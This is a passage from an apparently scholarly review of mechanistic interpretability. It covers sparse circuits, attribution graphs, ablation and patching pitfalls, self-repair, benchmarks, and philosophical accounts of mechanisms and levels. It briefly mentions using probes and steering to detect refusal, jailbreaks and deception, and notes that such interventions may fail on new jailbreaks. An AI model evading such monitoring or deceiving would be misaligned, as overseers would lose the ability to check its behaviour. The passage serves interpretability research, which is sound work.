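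Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability. Gao and colleagues do not expect them ever to match the most capable models, and had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. Each circuit also took a researcher about a day of work, even though the three tasks were chosen because they looked simple. The bracket circuit is more complicated than its diagram, because its six main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network.

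*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes an automated procedure for explaining single weights. The procedure could explain up to 20–30% of the non-zero weights that matter most to the model's predictions in sparse models, and at most 3% in ordinary ones. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) applies the sparse training method to models with about 416 million parameters that predict steps in formal proofs. The sparsest of these keeps one weight in ten non-zero, compared with about one in a thousand in OpenAI's sparsest models.

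### What the graphs take from their dictionaries

A circuit graph shows how the features in a dictionary connect, but it can't include features that the dictionary lacks. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature for saying "during" covered only some of the contexts, and larger dictionaries divided these contexts more finely. The same step can therefore appear as different nodes in the graphs for different prompts, and a person has to group the nodes by hand to see that they represent the same step.

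Errors in feature labels also carry over into the circuit graph. The researchers initially thought the lookup feature for "6 plus 9" was a feature for sums ending in 5, based only on examples of text. They found the mistake by plotting the feature's activity for every pair of two-digit numbers, but nobody can check every relevant input for features about refusal or deception.

A circuit graph also leaves out inactive features, even when their inactivity is part of the explanation. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, features for familiar people suppress "can't answer" features. The model answers a question about Michael Jordan partly because the "can't answer" features are off, but the graph doesn't show them. The researchers found them by comparing Jordan with an invented person, Michael Batkin, but they first had to suspect that something was missing.

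A graph of attention heads avoids these problems because it uses no dictionary, but it usually doesn't show what information the heads pass on. Weight-sparse models also do without a dictionary, and many of their nodes have clear meanings, but each circuit explains a model that was built to be interpretable. To apply the method to an ordinary model, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside it, with "bridges" that translate between the activations of the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change, the ordinary model became much more likely to use the other type. A similar experiment with colons at the end of a line had a weaker effect. Each bridge is a sparse autoencoder whose features are the sparse model's own activations, so explaining an ordinary model this way still depends on a dictionary, although its entries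 are already connected to one another in the sparse model.

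## Whether features and circuits pass the test for belonging to a mechanism

Interpretability researchers already have a technique for each of the four conditions of matched interlevel experiments. Ablating a component inhibits it. Steering it, or patching in its activation from another prompt, stimulates it. Researchers observe it by recording its activation on prompts that produce the behaviour. The matching condition requires the imposed activation to lie in the range that the component reaches on ordinary prompts. The unsigned web guide *The Neuroscience Lens* likens these interventions to lesions and electrical stimulation, and criticises most papers for reporting only ablations.

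The Texas features in Claude 3.5 Haiku come fairly close to passing the test. They were active when the model answered "Austin", and replacing them with the California features changed the answer to "Sacramento". That experiment combined inhibition with stimulation, so it doesn't show the effect of either alone. For places outside the United States, the researchers sometimes had to activate the new features more strongly, which may have taken them outside their natural range.

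### A network with four units

A very small network shows how a unit can fail the test. Its input a is either 0 or 1. Units P, Q and S each copy a, and unit B is always 1. The output is 1 when P + Q + 2B is at least 3, and 0 otherwise, so S has no effect on the output. The sum is 4 when a = 1 and 2 when a = 0, so the output always equals the input. This is the phenomenon to be explained.

| Unit | Set to 0 when a = 1 | Set to 1 when a = 0 | Value on ordinary inputs |
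|---|---|---|---|
| P | Output stays 1 | Output becomes 1 | Same as a |
| P and Q together | Output becomes 0 | Output becomes 1 | Same as a |
| S | Output stays 1 | Output stays 0 | Same as a |
| B | Output becomes 0 | No change, since B is already 1 | Always 1 |

Only P and Q together meet all four conditions. P alone fails the inhibition condition, because the total is still 3 without it. S is only a correlate. Like the bicycle's bottom bracket, B is necessary but doesn't respond to the input. A researcher could force the output to 1 by raising B to 2 when a = 0, but this would violate the matching condition, because B is never 2 in normal operation.

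### Information that nothing reads

Researchers can easily mistake units like S for components, because recording activations takes less work than intervening on them. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) sets out what each kind of evidence supports, using refusal as an example. If a probe can predict refusals from a layer, refusal is decodable there, but the model may not represent it there. If an intervention at that layer changes how often the model refuses, researchers have shown that effect only under the conditions they tested. They may not have found the whole mechanism for refusal, and the intervention may not work on new jailbreaks. The paper cites a study by Tan and colleagues as a case where a probe was accurate but steering along the same direction didn't reliably change behaviour.

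*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites similar findings that language models encode some linguistic properties their training task didn't require, and that a probe's accuracy for a property is a poor guide to how much the property matters to the model's behaviour.

Each MLP in GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons, but the matrix that writes their activity into the residual stream has only 768 outputs. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) points out that at least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no effect on anything later in the network. A probe trained on the neurons can still use those dimensions.

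### Self-repair

Backup heads like those in the indirect-object circuit are one case of a more general effect. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model on 1,209 prompts that called for a fact, such as which sport someone played. They measured each layer's direct effect, which is what its output adds to the score of the model's preferred token. They expected ablating a layer to lower the score by at least that much, since it should also disrupt later layers. For most layers and prompts, ablation lowered it by less.

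Later layers compensated, restoring about 70% of the lost score in the middle of the model. At layer 23 of 32, the size of the layer's direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in the compensation. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused backup heads, but this model was trained without dropout, so there must be another cause.

The compensation came from two sources. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than before, as one kidney does when the other is removed. Some late MLPs compensated without taking over the missing layer's work, because they normally lower the score of the preferred token and lowered it less once the attention layer was gone.

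Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found self-repair after ablating single attention heads, in several model families and on ordinary training text. They define self-repair as the difference between the change in the correct token's score and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head contributes 0.5 and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varies greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeds the lost contribution, so the model does better without the head.

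Perhaps 30% of it has a rather dull explanation. Before computing the final scores, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything else in the stream counts for more. For a head in the last layer with nothing after it but this step, the change in the score is

(r − 1) × (original score) + r × (change in the head's direct effect)

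where r is the old size divided by the new one. Suppose the original score is 10, the head contributes 0.5, and r is 1.02. Then the score changes by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31 instead of −0.5. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than a third of the head's contribution.

When ablating a head changes little, the head may be unimportant, it may have a backup, another component may be suppressing the answer less, or the rescaling may be hiding the effect of the ablation. Neural network researchers can tell these apart more easily than physiologists can, because they can record every later layer during the ablation and see what changed.

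Researchers can also remove several suspected components at once. Hu and colleagues describe such an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement through a short delay. When neuroscientists briefly silenced the relevant area in one hemisphere, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both hemispheres, it had not recovered by the end of the delay. Apparently either hemisphere could hold the plan and restore it in the other. This kind of search requires many tests when nobody knows where the backup is. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs and nearly half a million triples.

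Ablation can exaggerate a component's importance too. In zebra finches, suddenly silencing one brain region involved in song disrupts singing at once, while birds with a permanent lesion there recover. The sudden silencing disturbs other regions that normally receive signals from the silenced one. Ablating part of a neural network is just as sudden, and the rest of the network has no chance to adjust.

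### Activations outside the natural range

Holding Anthropic's feature for transit infrastructure at five times its highest normal activation changed the model's answer about the grocery store. This meets the stimulation condition but violates the matching condition, much like raising B to 2. *The Neuroscience Lens* recommends testing at least five steering strengths, because an effect is poor evidence about the intended part if it appears only at strengths that also damage unrelated abilities.

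Ablation can also push activations outside their natural range. Rushing and Nanda measured how often ablating one head in a small model shrank the residual stream on the tokens where the head contributed most. The residual stream shrank on about 91% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with its output on other text, 99% when they used its average output, and 100% when they used zero. Setting another head's output to zero sometimes raised the right token's score, even though the head had been contributing to that score.

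A common remedy is to use only values that a component takes on some real input. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) follows this rule throughout the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, patching in activations from a second prompt in every evaluation. This seems to satisfy the matching condition for an attention head or a whole layer, but less clearly for a single direction.

### Dormant pathways

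Patching a direction v changes only the part of the activation that lies along v:

h becomes h + (p′ − p)v

where p is the current projection onto v and p′ is the projection on the other input. Makelov and colleagues show what can go wrong with a network that has three hidden units. For an input x, the units are h₁ = x, h₂ = 0 and h₃ = x, and the output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. Nothing reads h₁. The output would respond to h₂, but h₂ is always zero, so they call it dormant. The signal travels through h₃.

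Now let v point halfway between h₁ and h₂, so that v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0). All four conditions hold:

1. Inhibition: with x = 1, giving v its value for x = 0 makes the units (½, −½, 1), and the output falls to 0.
2. Stimulation: with x = 0, giving v its value for x = 1 makes the units (½, ½, 0), and the output rises to 1.
3. Activation: the projection onto v is x/√2, so it rises and falls with the input.
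4. Matching: the imposed projections are exactly the ones that occur on ordinary inputs.

Yet the patch works only because it makes h₂ nonzero, which never happens in normal operation. Although the projection onto v stays in its natural range, the full activation is one the network never normally produces.

Baumgartner and Casini use a similar two-path case against the same four conditions. In their case, a part passes although the input never affects the output through it. Their case requires the background to change between experiments, but here it never changes, so keeping it stable doesn't prevent the problem. The test they recommend does give the expected answer. If researchers hold h₃ at 0 and change the input from 0 to 1, the units become (1, 0, 0) and the output stays at 0, so v fails. But to run this test, researchers must already know that h₃ is the other path.

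Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. They looked for a direction that determines which of the two names the Name Mover Heads avoid, and trained it so that patching it would change the output as intended. They scored each patch by how much it reduced the model's preference for the right name, with 100% meaning that it removed the preference on average. A direction among the neurons of the layer 8 MLP scored 46.7%. Patching that entire MLP scored −8%, so it slightly strengthened the preference. When they kept only the part of the direction that can affect later layers, the score fell to 13.5%, and the part that cannot affect them scored 0% on its own. Most of the effect came from combining the two parts, as in the toy network.

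The method can also succeed. A direction in the residual stream just after layer 8 scored 140.7%, and the whole residual stream there scored 123.6%. Makelov and colleagues ran further experiments on this direction and concluded that the model uses it.

They consider another description of the MLP result, in which the layer contains two real signals that normally cancel out. They find this implausible because almost every MLP between two communicating components would have to contain such a pair. Wu and colleagues have disputed their interpretation.

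Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, explain more generally how a direction can have a larger effect than the activation it belongs to. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of patching all of it. A direction can therefore have the larger effect only if the rest of the activation pushes the output the other way. If the approximation holds for the layer 8 MLP, the rest of its activation must contribute about −55%.

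They trained directions with distributed alignment search, the usual method, which adjusts a direction until patching it produces the output that the other prompt calls for. They did this in six small models at 18,221 sites, each of which is one region of a sentence at one layer. At 16,489 sites, patching the learned direction had a significantly larger effect than patching the whole activation. At 4,300 sites, patching the direction changed the output although patching the whole activation had no significant positive effect, either alone or together with another region of the sentence. Most of these effects were small, with a median of 4% of the effect of changing the entire prompt.

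Some excesses were very large. In one movie review, patching the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 had 9% of the effect of changing the prompt, while patching only the learned direction had 86%. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation instead of rewarding a larger effect, so it had come from the training objective and not from the network. Patching the whole component first would reveal many such cases and takes only a few runs of the model.

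### Changing the prompt and changing the behaviour

In a language model, the top-down half of Craver's original test could mean either changing the prompt or retraining the model so that it responds differently to the same prompt.

Almost all interpretability experiments do the first, and matched interlevel experiments require nothing more. Baumgartner and Casini object that this changes only the input to the phenomenon, not the phenomenon itself. If the phenomenon is how a worm's movement depends on being tapped, tapping the worm doesn't change that dependence, and changing it would require rewiring the worm's brain.

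*The Neuroscience Lens* argues that constitutive relevance requires the second experiment. It suggests training a model until it can no longer identify indirect objects, then checking whether the Name Mover Heads have stopped copying names. It says researchers rarely do this. The closest evidence that Hu and colleagues cite concerns the opposite case, in which the behaviour stays the same. As a model trains, the algorithm for a task can remain fairly stable while the components that carry it out change.

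Retraining would be harder to interpret than the guide suggests. Suppose someone retrains the network with units P, Q, S and B to always output 0, and training does this by raising the threshold from 3 to 5. P and Q were components of the mechanism for the old behaviour, but they still copy the input exactly as before, so a researcher who looked only at them would wrongly conclude that they had been irrelevant. Retraining also adjusts many weights at once, so it may change unrelated parts, just as someone who stops a car with a hammer may also break the windscreen.

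Craver's own top-down experiments were closer to changing the prompt, since they consisted of getting a person or an animal to perform a task. Retraining experiments would still be worth doing. If researchers removed a behaviour in many different ways and at least one of the proposed components changed each time, that would be the kind of evidence No De-Coupling requires.

### Features, neurons and circuits on a benchmark

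The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has one track for variables and another for circuits. In the first, researchers propose a simple algorithm that the model might be using and try to find where the model stores one of the algorithm's variables. For two-digit addition, the variable is whether to carry a one. The researchers run the model on 17 + 25, which requires carrying, and replace the supposed carry variable with its value from 30 + 47, which does not. If they have found the right place, the answer should change from 42 to 32. The algorithm is called a causal abstraction of the network when interventions on the algorithm match interventions on the network.

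Mueller and colleagues compared several ways of choosing what to patch. The table gives the percentage of patches that produced the predicted output, averaged over layers, with the best layer in brackets. The first variable is the position of the right answer in a multiple-choice science question.

| What they patched | Answer position, Gemma 2 | Answer position, Llama 3.1 | Carried one, Gemma 2 | Carried one, Llama 3.1 |
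|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions from distributed alignment search | 76 (88) | 74 (84) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |
| Selected coordinates of the activation | 63 (80) | 69 (82) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Selected sparse autoencoder features | 54 (70) | 55 (67) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |

Dictionary features did no better than plain coordinates, and often did worse. Mueller and colleagues call these coordinates neurons, but on these tasks they belong to the residual stream, where the choice of axes is arbitrary, so the result counts more heavily against the dictionaries. The low scores for addition may have a different cause, since a model can add without carrying ones. The attribution graph for 36 + 59 showed Claude 3.5 Haiku using lookup features and a separate estimate of the sum's approximate size.

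The lead of distributed alignment search also calls for caution, because Tanyel and Ayvaz found the method's effects to be inflated. Their tests included accuracy, the measure used here. The learned direction had too large an effect at 16,489 sites, and at 8,800 of these it also produced the new answer significantly more often than patching the whole activation did. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports substantial improvements on this track from methods that use non-linear functions during training. More flexible methods could find variables that a linear method misses, but they may also be better at creating effects that the network would not produce on its own.

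The second track scores circuits made of ordinary model components. Researchers build circuits of many sizes, from 0.1% of the model's edges to all of them, and measure how far each one's performance is from the full model's. A score of 0 means no difference. On identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small, the best method scored 0.02 and random circuits scored 0.75. On difficult science questions in Llama 3.1, the best method scored 0.18 and random circuits scored 0.74. In a model trained to contain a known circuit, the best method ranked a real edge above a false one about 81% of the time.

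The benchmark shows that researchers can find small sets of components that reproduce a behaviour quite well. But according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once, and typically accounts for 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour. The benchmark does not show whether features or circuits explain more, because its two tracks share the same tasks but have different targets and scoring.

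### Causal relevance and causal role

A complete layer passes the test too easily. Patching every position of one layer has exactly the same effect as changing the prompt, because the rest of the network computes everything from that layer. Each complete layer therefore meets all four conditions for every behaviour the model has, but naming the layer would explain nothing. The four conditions don't require the part to be as small as possible, whereas No De-Coupling and Wang and colleagues' criteria for circuits both require minimality.

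Small parts can have a similar problem if many tasks depend on them. *The Neuroscience Lens* compares them to a factory's power line, without which no product gets made. Neuropsychologists deal with this by looking for a double dissociation, in which damage to one region impairs one ability but not another, and damage to a second region does the reverse. The equivalent for GPT-2 small would be to ablate the circuit for indirect objects and check whether the model can still complete "from the year 1973 to the year 19", then ablate the circuit for years and check whether it can still pick the right name as the indirect object.

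Hu and colleagues distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A component is causally relevant if changing it changes the behaviour. Its causal role is the operation it performs. Ablating components with different roles can have the same effect. In the four-unit network, removing B turns the output from 1 to 0, and so does removing P and Q together, but P and Q carry the input, while B determines how much input the network needs.

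Hu and colleagues recommend establishing a component's role by stating what operation it performs, then working out what should and should not change if that description is right. Wang and colleagues did this for the signal that the S-Inhibition Heads send to the Name Movers, and found that it mostly carries the position of the repeated name, not the name itself. Features help here because a feature's supposed content suggests what to test, as with the coffee feature that turned out to respond to the letters "coff".

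Published papers often do not distinguish these claims. *Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) examined 10 papers from four areas of mechanistic interpretability. None had a section on the assumptions its causal claims required, and the papers tended to present measures such as faithfulness or the effect of an ablation as if these were enough. Two human coders audited 30 papers and found the same general pattern, although the exact counts depended on the coding rules.

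### Whether an overlapping direction is a part

An attention head is easy to regard as a part of the model because it has its own weights and output. A direction in activation space is less clearly a part, because it involves many neurons that are also involved in many other directions. Craver's original test and No De-Coupling both apply only to parts of the system. Craver and colleagues dropped this requirement in 2021 and regard that as a side benefit of their new criterion. On their view, a feature only has to be causally between the input and the output to belong to the mechanism.

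Even under the older requirement, overlap does not necessarily disqualify a feature. Craver's formula concerns a part X and its activity Φ, and one part can do several things at once. For example, the throat is involved in both swallowing and speech. One could take a layer as the part and treat its activity along each direction as a separate activity.

However, researchers must be able to change one of these activities without changing the others. In the plane with three feature directions, adding feature 2 to an activation that contains feature 1 halves the reading for feature 1. Stimulating feature 2 has inhibited feature 1, so the experiment is not an ideal intervention on either. Interference is usually much smaller in a real model, so features can be separate enough for practical purposes, but researchers have to check this for the features they study.

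Makelov and colleagues' three-unit network raises a harder problem. The direction v looked like an illusion because h₃ seemed to carry the signal. But the same hidden layer can also be described by three perpendicular directions: v, (1, −1, 2) and (1, −1, −1). On ordinary inputs, the projection onto v varies and affects the output. The projection onto (1, −1, 2) also varies but doesn't affect the output, and the projection onto (1, −1, −1) is always zero. In this description, v carries the signal, and h₃ is the odd mixture of a direction that doesn't affect the output and a dormant one.

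The result of Baumgartner and Casini's test depends on what researchers hold fixed, so it can't settle the matter. When the input changes, v fails if they hold h₃ fixed but passes if they hold the other two new directions fixed instead. Makelov and colleagues accept that the distinction is artificial in this toy network, which has no non-linear function to set any of its units apart. They think GPT-2 small is different, because a description that made the MLP direction look genuine would have to mix the activations of an MLP with those of the residual stream, and these are separate components of the model.

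## Whether features and circuits belong to different levels

Interpretability researchers often refer to features and circuits as levels. For example, *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) sorts earlier research into a representation level, a circuit level and a feature level. If features and circuits are on different levels, researchers may not have to choose between them, just as a biologist can study both the eye and its cells. But "level" has many meanings, and researchers seldom say which one they mean.

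In *Levels*, Craver recommends asking what kinds of things are on the levels, what puts one thing above another, and what puts two things on the same level. The answers may concern size, rank in an army, or the order of steps in a process. For neural networks, the two most important meanings of "level" come from the neuroscientist David Marr and from Craver himself.

### Marr's levels

Marr distinguished three questions about any system that processes information. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), in *Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, apply them to a cash register:

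1. Computational level: what does it compute? It adds.
2. Algorithmic level: how does it represent the numbers, and what steps does it follow? It might use decimal numerals, add the last digits first and carry a one when they come to ten or more. With binary or Roman numerals, the steps would be different.
3. Implementation level: what carries out these steps? It could be gears or a silicon chip.

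All three answers describe the whole cash register. The chip runs the algorithm, but it is not a part of the algorithm and does not cause it in the way that pressing a key causes a number to appear. Craver calls this relation realization and points out that it can depend on context. For example, a machine that only subtracts can be used for division if its inputs are logarithms, because the difference between two logarithms is the logarithm of a quotient.

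Researchers disagree about where circuits belong in this scheme. He et al. associate them with implementation. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) place both features and circuits on the algorithmic level, which covers representations and the steps that use them. They call research on features semantic interpretation, since it is about what a network represents, and research on circuits algorithmic interpretation, since it is about what the network does with those representations.

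Both placements can be right, because a circuit can support claims at either level. "Find the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left" is an algorithm, while the list of the 26 attention heads that carry it out in GPT-2 small describes the implementation. The same is true of features. A researcher might claim that a model tracks whether the subject is plural, or that certain neurons encode this. Marr's levels therefore classify claims about a network and don't separate features from circuits.

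### Craver's levels of mechanisms

Craver's levels relate parts to wholes. One thing's activity is at a lower level than another's if and only if the first activity is a component of the second. For example, when a rat learns its way through a maze, its hippocampus forms a map of the maze. Forming the map involves strengthening connections between neurons, which in turn involves opening certain receptors. Each component is one level below the activity it helps make up.

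These levels exist only within one mechanism. It makes no sense to ask whether the hippocampus is on a higher level than the filtering units of the kidney, because neither contributes to what the other does. Even a cell inside the hippocampus is on a lower level only relative to the hippocampal activities it contributes to. Two components of one mechanism are on the same level only in the weak sense that neither is a component of the other.

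A network's layers are what Craver calls levels of processing, not levels of mechanisms. Layer 3 comes before layer 4 but isn't part of it, just as the retina comes before the visual cortex. Levels of processing are ordered causally, whereas a component of a mechanism does not cause the whole it belongs to.

Some philosophers would prefer to drop the word "level". *Levels of Organization* argues that levels of mechanisms are fundamentally problematic and that scale and composition can replace them. *Defending Levels* replies that this is an overreaction and that specifying which kind of level one means is enough. The dispute matters little for features and circuits, because both sides still have to ask what is part of what.

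### How features and circuits nest

The curve detectors in the vision network InceptionV1 are part of one circuit and the product of a smaller one. They feed neurons that detect circles, so detecting curves is a component of detecting circles. Cammarata and colleagues traced curve detection back through early curves and lines to simple edge filters. Detecting lines is therefore a component of detecting curves, two levels below detecting circles.

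This seems to conflict with the point about layers, because the line detectors are in earlier layers and cause the curve detectors to fire. Craver resolves a similar puzzle about long-term potentiation. The name can refer to a process, which begins with rapid stimulation and ends with a stronger connection, or to the stronger connection itself. The opening of a receptor is part of the process and a cause of the result. Likewise, detecting lines is part of the process of detecting curves, which begins with the photograph, and a cause of the curve detector's final activation. The process of computing a feature therefore includes the computation of earlier features, but the feature itself, as a variable in one layer, does not contain the earlier variables.

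A feature is made up of the activity of the neurons in its own layer. If the feature is a direction, its strength is a weighted sum of their activations. This makes the feature more like an aggregate, such as the mass of a sand pile, than a mechanism. The comparison isn't exact, because swapping two grains leaves the mass unchanged, while swapping the activations of two neurons with different weights changes the sum. Craver allows for a spectrum between pure sums and organised mechanisms.

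Nesting doesn't always give each feature a single rank. In the attribution graph for "the capital of the state containing Dallas", the Dallas features contribute to "Austin" both through the Texas features and directly. On the indirect route, they are components of identifying the state, which is a component of naming its capital. On the direct route, they are only one level below the whole task. This isn't a problem for Craver's account, which doesn't assign absolute ranks, but it means the circuits are not strictly nested.

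A harder case is a feature that extends over many layers. Suppose an MLP in layer 3 writes "the subject is plural" into the residual stream as a direction with strength 1. A head in layer 5 reads it to choose a verb. An MLP in layer 8 then raises the strength to 2, and a head in layer 10 reads it to choose a pronoun. If all this is one feature, the circuit for the verb uses only its early part, so the circuit doesn't contain the whole feature. The mechanism that produces the feature doesn't contain the whole circuit either, because the circuit also has to find a suitable verb.

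A single component can span several places. Craver's example is the synapse, which consists of part of one cell, part of another and the gap between them. These parts count as one component because together they transmit a signal. The plural feature is different because its early and late parts contribute to different behaviours.

Researchers can restore the nesting by treating the direction in each layer as a separate variable. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists the nodes of a circuit as one of four things researchers mean by "feature", along with neurons, directions and dictionary entries. A feature in this sense is part of a circuit by definition. But "the model represents the subject as plural" then becomes a claim about several variables in several circuits. That claim might still usefully explain why the verb and the pronoun agree, even though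 it spans the circuits for both.

### Connected neurons or representational spaces

Some researchers regard the two kinds of explanation as rivals. The argument comes from neuroscience, where Barack and Krakauer contrasted two views in 2021. One of these, the Hopfieldian view, inspired a similar approach to AI, according to He and colleagues.

The opposing view, called Sherringtonian, is named after Charles Sherrington, who studied reflexes. On this view, neuroscientists explain thinking as they explain a reflex, by identifying particular neurons and their connections. On the Hopfieldian view, named after the physicist John Hopfield, they explain it by representational spaces. The activity of a population of neurons is a point in a space with many dimensions, and different regions represent different things. Thinking is movement through the space or a transformation from one space to another.

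In one experiment, monkeys judge which way a cloud of dots is mostly moving. The Sherringtonian explanation is that neurons sensitive to motion pass signals to neurons in another brain area, which add up the evidence until it reaches a threshold. But many neurons in that area don't individually add up evidence. The accumulation becomes clear only in their combined activity, as the Hopfieldian view would predict.

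In another experiment, monkeys had to remember a sequence of two images. The activity of the recorded population of neurons varied along more independent dimensions when the monkeys answered correctly than when they made mistakes. The number of dimensions helps explain the mistakes, and it isn't a property of any single neuron.

There are also more general arguments for the Hopfieldian view. One is that the same wave of the hand can be a greeting or a call for help, and the brain would soon run out of neurons if every meaning needed its own chain of them. Another is that separate neurons for "snow", "is" and "white" would not represent the thought that snow is white, since none of them represents the whole thought. Finally, nobody has described how the brain could compute by rapidly changing which neurons are connected, so the Sherringtonian view can explain computation only through fixed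 connections and what individual neurons do with their inputs.

Neurons still matter on the Hopfieldian view, because they and their connections explain the representational space, which in turn explains thinking. In the same way, a throw explains a ball's speed, and the speed explains why a window breaks. The disagreement is over whether the explanation of thinking itself should refer to the space or to the neurons and their connections.

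These arguments are less effective against circuits in a transformer. In a circuit of dictionary features, each node is a direction in the activity of a whole population, so there is no need to assume that single neurons carry the content. A transformer's attention heads also determine, for each input, which positions pass information to which, and this is what nobody has described according to the last argument. The same Name Mover Heads can therefore copy "Mary" in one sentence and another name in the next.

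Some computations may be easier to understand as movement through a space than as a graph of parts. Barez and colleagues mention studies from the 1990s of recurrent networks, which read a sentence one token at a time. Researchers grouped a network's activations into a small number of states, then described how each new token moved the network from one state to another, without saying which components did what.

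### Representation Engineering

Zou and colleagues brought the Hopfieldian approach to language models in 2023 with Representation Engineering. Researchers typically run a model on pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as whether they ask for an honest answer, and look for a direction that separates the two sets of activations. They then use that direction to monitor or steer the model.

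In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) recommend this approach as an alternative to tracing circuits. They report that it has made models more honest and more resistant to attacks, and has removed dangerous knowledge from them. They also note that models often behave much the same after researchers delete entire layers. They conclude that studying single components reveals far less than studying how the components are organised.

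A direction for honesty is a feature in the terminology of dictionaries and circuits, so Representation Engineering studies features without circuits. This can be enough for control, but it has the same gaps as a feature dictionary without a circuit graph, and steering may work through a dormant pathway.

The argument from deleted layers also supports circuits at least as much as it supports directions. Every definition of a mechanism includes organisation, which a circuit graph is meant to describe. McGrath and colleagues explained why ablating a layer did so little damage by pointing to particular later layers that compensated for the loss.

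### Representations as a sketch of a mechanism

Philosophers had a similar dispute over whether psychology is independent of neuroscience. Psychologists often use functional analysis, which explains an ability by dividing it into simpler ones, such as storing and retrieving a memory, without identifying the parts of the brain responsible. In *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches* (2011), Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued that a functional analysis is a mechanistic explanation with some of the structure left out, rather than a separate kind of explanation.

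By the same reasoning, "the model represents Dallas as being in Texas and then recalls the capital of Texas" is a sketch, and an attribution graph fills in some of what is missing. Filling in the missing parts can also show that a sketch is wrong. For example, the explanation that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds by carrying the one would conflict with the attribution graph for 36 + 59, however well it fitted the model's answers.

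One objection is that psychological and neuroscientific models may not fit together. According to *explanatory autonomy of cognitive models* (2020), they start from different basic concepts, account for different experiments and face different tests. If so, we can't assume that filling in one will produce the other.

Another objection is that adding the mechanism makes some explanations worse. Hochstein's *Mechanistic Mayhem* describes Mazviita Chirimuuta's example of efficient coding, where neuroscientists explain an arrangement of neurons by showing that it carries information efficiently. The explanation applies to any mechanism with that arrangement, so details about a particular one add nothing. David Kaplan and Craver reply that they only ever asked for relevant details, and that such models are still mechanistic explanations, though abstract and limited ones.

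Superposition is a similar case in neural networks. Features that rarely occur together interfere little with each other, which explains why training produces superposition but not how the network gets from a given input to its output. This explanation is not an alternative to a circuit, and adding detail would not turn it into one. This suggests that some explanations in terms of representations are not sketches of mechanisms.

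Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, accepts that functional analysis is not a separate kind of explanation just because it leaves out structure, but offers a different reason for separating it from mechanistic explanation. A functional analysis refers to the structure of a task. If what makes something a task doesn't depend on the mechanism that performs it, functional analysis includes something that a mechanistic explanation lacks. For example, "Mary" is the right completion in the sentence about Mary and John because of how English works, and studying GPT-2's attention heads would not establish that.

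The sketch argument is strongest for claims about how a model produced a particular answer. A claim that the model used a representation to produce the answer implies that one part of the model produced that representation and another part read it.

### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, give features and circuits different roles in one account. They start from the idea that understanding something means grasping how things are connected, and distinguish three tiers:

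1. Conceptual understanding: a feature, such as the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, connects the many ways in which one thing can appear.
2. Understanding the state of the world: the model links features to represent a fact, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player.
3. Principled understanding: a compact circuit captures a rule that covers many facts, so the model no longer has to memorise each of them.

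The main evidence for the third tier is grokking, in which a model seems only to memorise its training examples for a long time, then suddenly becomes good at examples it has never seen. Measures of the model's internal complexity usually fall then too.

These tiers are not levels in Craver's sense. They rank what a model has achieved, and a lower tier isn't part of a higher one. Recognising the Golden Gate Bridge in a photograph takes a lot of computation, so even a feature on the first tier needs a circuit to produce it. Beckmann and Queloz also use "circuit" for something more specific than a subgraph that carries out a task, since such a subgraph might just retrieve a memorised fact.

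Beckmann and Queloz's scheme is still useful for deciding what a finding shows. A feature for Michael Jordan is evidence that the model has the concept, but not that it knows any facts about him. They stress that the tiers coexist, so a model that has learned a general rule may still use crude shortcuts.

### Explanatory pluralism

Williams and colleagues recommend explanatory pluralism, the view that understanding a system often takes several models that divide it up differently and serve different purposes. One way of dividing a network might be best for controlling its outputs, another for understanding how it generalises and a third for detecting deception.

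The experiments with harmful requests fit this view. The linear probe was the best tool for detecting such requests, but a researcher would learn little from it about how the model recognises them.

Pluralism allows different accounts of a model to describe different things, but it doesn't justify accepting accounts that contradict each other. If one account implies that changing a certain variable will change the model's answer, and another implies that it won't, researchers can run an experiment to find out which is wrong. They therefore need a way to check whether a simple description and a detailed one agree about what would happen under interventions.

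### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction provides such a check. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, compare a detailed model L, such as a neural network, with a simpler model H, such as an algorithm. A map τ translates the values of the variables in L into values of the variables in H. A second map, ω, translates interventions on L into interventions on H. The two models match if

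τ(run(L, i)) = run(H, ω(i))

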